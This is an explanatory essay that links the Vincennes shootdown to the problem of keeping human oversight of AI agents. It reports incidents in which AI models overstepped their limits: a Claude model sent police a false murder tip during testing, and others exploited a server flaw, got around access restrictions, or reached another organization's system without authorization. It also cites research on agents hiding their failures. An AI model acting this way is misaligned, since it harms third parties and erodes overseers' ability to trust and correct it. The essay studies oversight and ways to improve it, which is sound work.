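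His comparison shows that people without a computerized command system can also persuade themselves to shoot down an airliner. This is evidence against treating the 1988 shootdown as a new kind of failure that only a ship like the *Vincennes* could produce. Computers may still have contributed to it, since the same kind of mistake can have different causes.

A year before, a crew in the Gulf with simpler equipment had also misjudged an aircraft, but had made the opposite mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit USS *Stark*, a frigate of the same class as the *Sides*, with two Exocet missiles. According to Rochlin, the crew had not recognized the aircraft as a possible threat or got their missile defences ready.

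The two mistakes are connected. After the *Stark*, the Navy made clear to captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing, and the inquiry listed the *Stark* among the reasons for Rogers's decision. Crews that fire sooner will stop more real attackers but also shoot down more harmless aircraft, unless they get better at telling the two apart. Aegis could not make that distinction for them, and Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft.

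### What one case can show

There is fairly good evidence that computers contributed to the shootdown in particular ways, though it supports a narrower claim than Rochlin's. The best of it comes from the inquiry, which stated that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and then recommended that the Navy look at changing the design so that the identification equipment would follow the selected aircraft automatically and the large screens could show altitude. The inquiry also observed that naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate", which is close to Rochlin's argument about speed. A single shootdown cannot show whether Aegis ships misidentify aircraft more often than other ships do. That would require a count of right and wrong decisions on both kinds of ship in similar danger.

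Nobody can say whether better displays would have saved the airliner. The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports that the airliner was descending mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last of these reports may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still flying towards the ship and had not answered the warnings. The investigators themselves thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computers.

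## Can people who oversee AI systems keep the picture?

Many programmers now give an AI agent a goal and review the code it produces instead of writing it themselves. An agent is software, built on a language model, that can plan a task, edit files, run tests and try again without a person directing each step. The programmer's job becomes a form of supervisory control. People in AI policy usually call this *human oversight*, which means monitoring an AI system with the knowledge, time and power to correct or stop it.

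In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of AI tools. After asking an agent to build something, one would check a few functions and carry on without reading the code. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. A third checked a system's work at first but stopped once the system seemed to be doing a good job.

Companies that test AI models have far more to review than any programmer does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, records of what its Claude models did in tests, training and other settings. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work.

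Suppose one person reviews every change that ten AI agents make to a company's software, and each agent makes 30 changes an hour. The reviewer has 300 changes an hour to check, or 12 seconds for each. If one difficult change takes ten minutes to understand, another 50 arrive in the meantime.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the out-of-the-loop problem affects people who use AI agents. Agents produce plans, actions and results faster than users can study them. Users also have work to finish, so they start approving the agent's requests without reading them properly. Meanwhile, their skills fade, which makes the problem worse.

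When training an agent, developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely.

The claims about inattention have some direct support. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of developers who use software agents. Experienced developers in the study assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

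The claims about lasting decline involve more inference. One study cited as evidence found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But those people were writing, not supervising an agent, and a brain measurement does not show that they would miss more errors. Much of the other evidence is about people who use AI to do a task, so it does not support the paper's slogan that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who checks an agent's work carefully might keep their skills. A direct test would follow the same overseers for months and count the errors they catch. The training loop is also a hypothesis, and the paper describes it as "potential".

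Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize one step in a plan already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

People in the loop can also help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which agents performed better when they worked with a person. But to get this benefit, people have to notice when the agent goes wrong.

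### What programmers caught and missed

Dissanayake and colleagues tested this on 36 people who knew at least basic Python, most of them intermediate programmers. Each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct solution, one with an error that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a *silent defect*, an error the checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent, and they moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied.

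They fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had not simply waved the code through. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
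| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Participants most often failed by checking the agent's work without checking the right thing. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would not come to zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In five attempts, participants saw evidence of the defect but did not understand what it meant, so their situation awareness failed at comprehension rather than perception.

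Programming skill seems to have mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though the groups had only six and seven people.

A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

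The experiment cannot show that using an agent made anyone worse at finding errors, because no comparison group wrote the code by hand. The 39 percent is also not a general rate, since success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial tasks, and this one did too. The experiment is still good evidence that people can check an agent's work and feel sure of it without understanding the part that matters.

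### A false tip to the police

In those tasks, somebody was at least looking. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and nobody noticed for more than two months.

Anthropic had a Claude model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which was a police page with a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. The model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

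Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The website had marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a less established source, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, which would be 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

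The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to access data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact".

An incident that Anthropic considers more serious took even longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later used an AI agent to search for such cases, but it missed a set of transcripts that included this incident. The company came across them in August while preparing transcripts for METR,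 an outside evaluator.

Rochlin's book is decades older than these systems, so applying his idea to them extends his argument. On that reading, the two cases involve different failures. The published accounts of the police tip don't mention anyone following the model's actions as it took them. Anthropic had the information in its logs, but apparently no one had put it together into a picture. In the January case, the people running the test seem to have had a false picture, since they had set it up as a simulation cut off from the internet.

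### How far the comparison holds

An officer who loses the bubble once had it, but a reviewer who receives finished code may never have had a picture of how it works. The reviewer is more like an officer on a casual visit to a carrier's operations center. One of Dissanayake's participants understood what the code was supposed to produce but not all of how it worked, and accepted it after running tests. This person needs a way to build a picture, which is a different problem from keeping an existing one.

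Time is the biggest difference. Unlike aircraft, the 300 changes in the invented example can wait in a queue, and the reviewer can undo a bad one later. Software teams that are willing to work more slowly can therefore have the slack that controllers lack. They lose this advantage once an agent acts outside the test environment, where it may delete files, make payments or publish private data, and no one can be sure of reversing the effects. Detectives can easily disregard a tip once they know it is false, but until then it could waste their time or point them towards an innocent person.

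Some oversight also does not need a single, current picture of everything. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person who corrects individual outputs as they appear from developers who watch for patterns over days or weeks. A developer can use a good sample to check whether a model's error rate is rising. But for a decision about one irreversible action, an error rate is not enough, and somebody has to understand that particular case.

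AI can overload overseers, but it can also help them build their picture. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in a few weeks, which no team of people could have done, and found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. But an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the system it reviews. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures or gave false reasons for their actions. A summary based on such an account could give the overseer a clear but false picture. It is safer to check summaries against the raw record of what the agent did, preferably with a tool that does not rely on the same model.

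### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring and policing, but usually not coding agents. Gaube and colleagues say this oversight is meant to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or stop the system. They must also stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

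Under the Act as passed in 2024, these rules were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for many systems, so anyone who has to comply will need to check the timetable in force.

This comes close to requiring that overseers have the bubble. But a legal duty to understand a system does not give them the time to do so. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically meet them at each decision. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they have no real means of preventing. An overseer who only approves or refuses an agent's requests is in much the same position as the captain of the *Vincennes*, who could authorize firing but depended on others for his picture of the situation.

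### Which remedies are likely to work?

Giving each person fewer agents to oversee would leave more time to review each change. Cutting the ten agents in the invented example to two would give the reviewer a minute per change instead of 12 seconds. Even a minute may be far too little. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the extra time probably went on fixing the defect, so the figures are not proof that working more slowly catches more defects. Still, at 10.8 minutes each, a reviewer would get through only five or six changes an hour. Many real changes are smaller than these tasks, and reviewing related changes together can save time, but a company that wants people to understand most of what its agents do will have to accept much less output from those agents.

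A reviewer can be required to check a random sample of changes. If the sample is five of the 300 changes each hour, any one bad change has a 1 in 60 chance of being included. A fault that appears in 60 changes has about a 63 percent chance of turning up at least once. Sampling is therefore much better at finding repeated faults than a single disastrous one, and it works only if the reviewer recognizes the fault.

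Requiring people to review a sample of the alerts a system hides may help keep them in practice. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system for submarines, where one technician watches a network of nearly a thousand devices while also helping to track other vessels. Warnings about a serious intrusion appear in the same list as notices about printer software. The system would hold back less important alerts when the boat is busy. The designers recognize that this could teach the technician to approve whatever remains, so they would keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly require the technician to review a sample. They have not tested the design, which rests on the hypothesis that conditions on the boat predict how well people review.

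Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. The programming experiment offers some indirect support. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their first-round results, though practice may account for some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, which suggests that asking overseers how sure they are is a poor substitute for testing them. If the effect of a visible failure does fade after one good result, errors would have to be planted often. Someone would also have to make sure that none of them stayed in the finished software.

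**Regular hands-on work** has the best evidence from before modern AI. People who briefly took over an automated task became better at spotting failures that the automation missed. The higher success rate of advanced programmers fits this, but it shows only that skilled people catch more. It doesn't establish whether an afternoon of manual coding each week would preserve the skill. An employer could test that fairly cheaply by randomly assigning some programmers these afternoons and comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

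The naval idea of the bubble can be applied to AI by naming a person to keep the picture. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that organizations must explicitly assign oversight to people and train them for it. Mitchell and colleagues add that this person should not benefit from approving the output, which rules out a programmer reviewing an agent's code to meet their own deadline. Both recommendations are based more on reasoning than on trials. Naming someone also achieves little if that person has to follow ten agents and has 12 seconds for each change.

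**Authority to pause.** An overseer who sees a problem also needs the authority to stop the system. Bot Mutiny reports that after the false police tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is like grounding aircraft, though it disrupts a testing company much less than it would an airport. Anthropic could have done the same in July, but had no reason to until someone read the logs. For actions that cannot be undone, it is safer to make the agent wait for approval by default, and to keep such requests rare enough that a person can study each one.
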